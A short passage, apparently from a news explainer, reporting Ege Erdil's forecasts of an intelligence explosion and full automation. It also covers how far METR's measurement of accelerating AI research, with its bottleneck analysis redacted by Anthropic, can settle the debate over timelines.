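Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the study of video game speedruns, expects a much longer wait. In a debate Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040.

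METR's measurement can't settle this disagreement, because the pace could double either through compounding gains or through a large one-time increase in research input, whose effect on the pace would fade. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which favours the shorter forecasts. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR found that further acceleration wouldn't need more compute or expected Anthropic to keep buying it.
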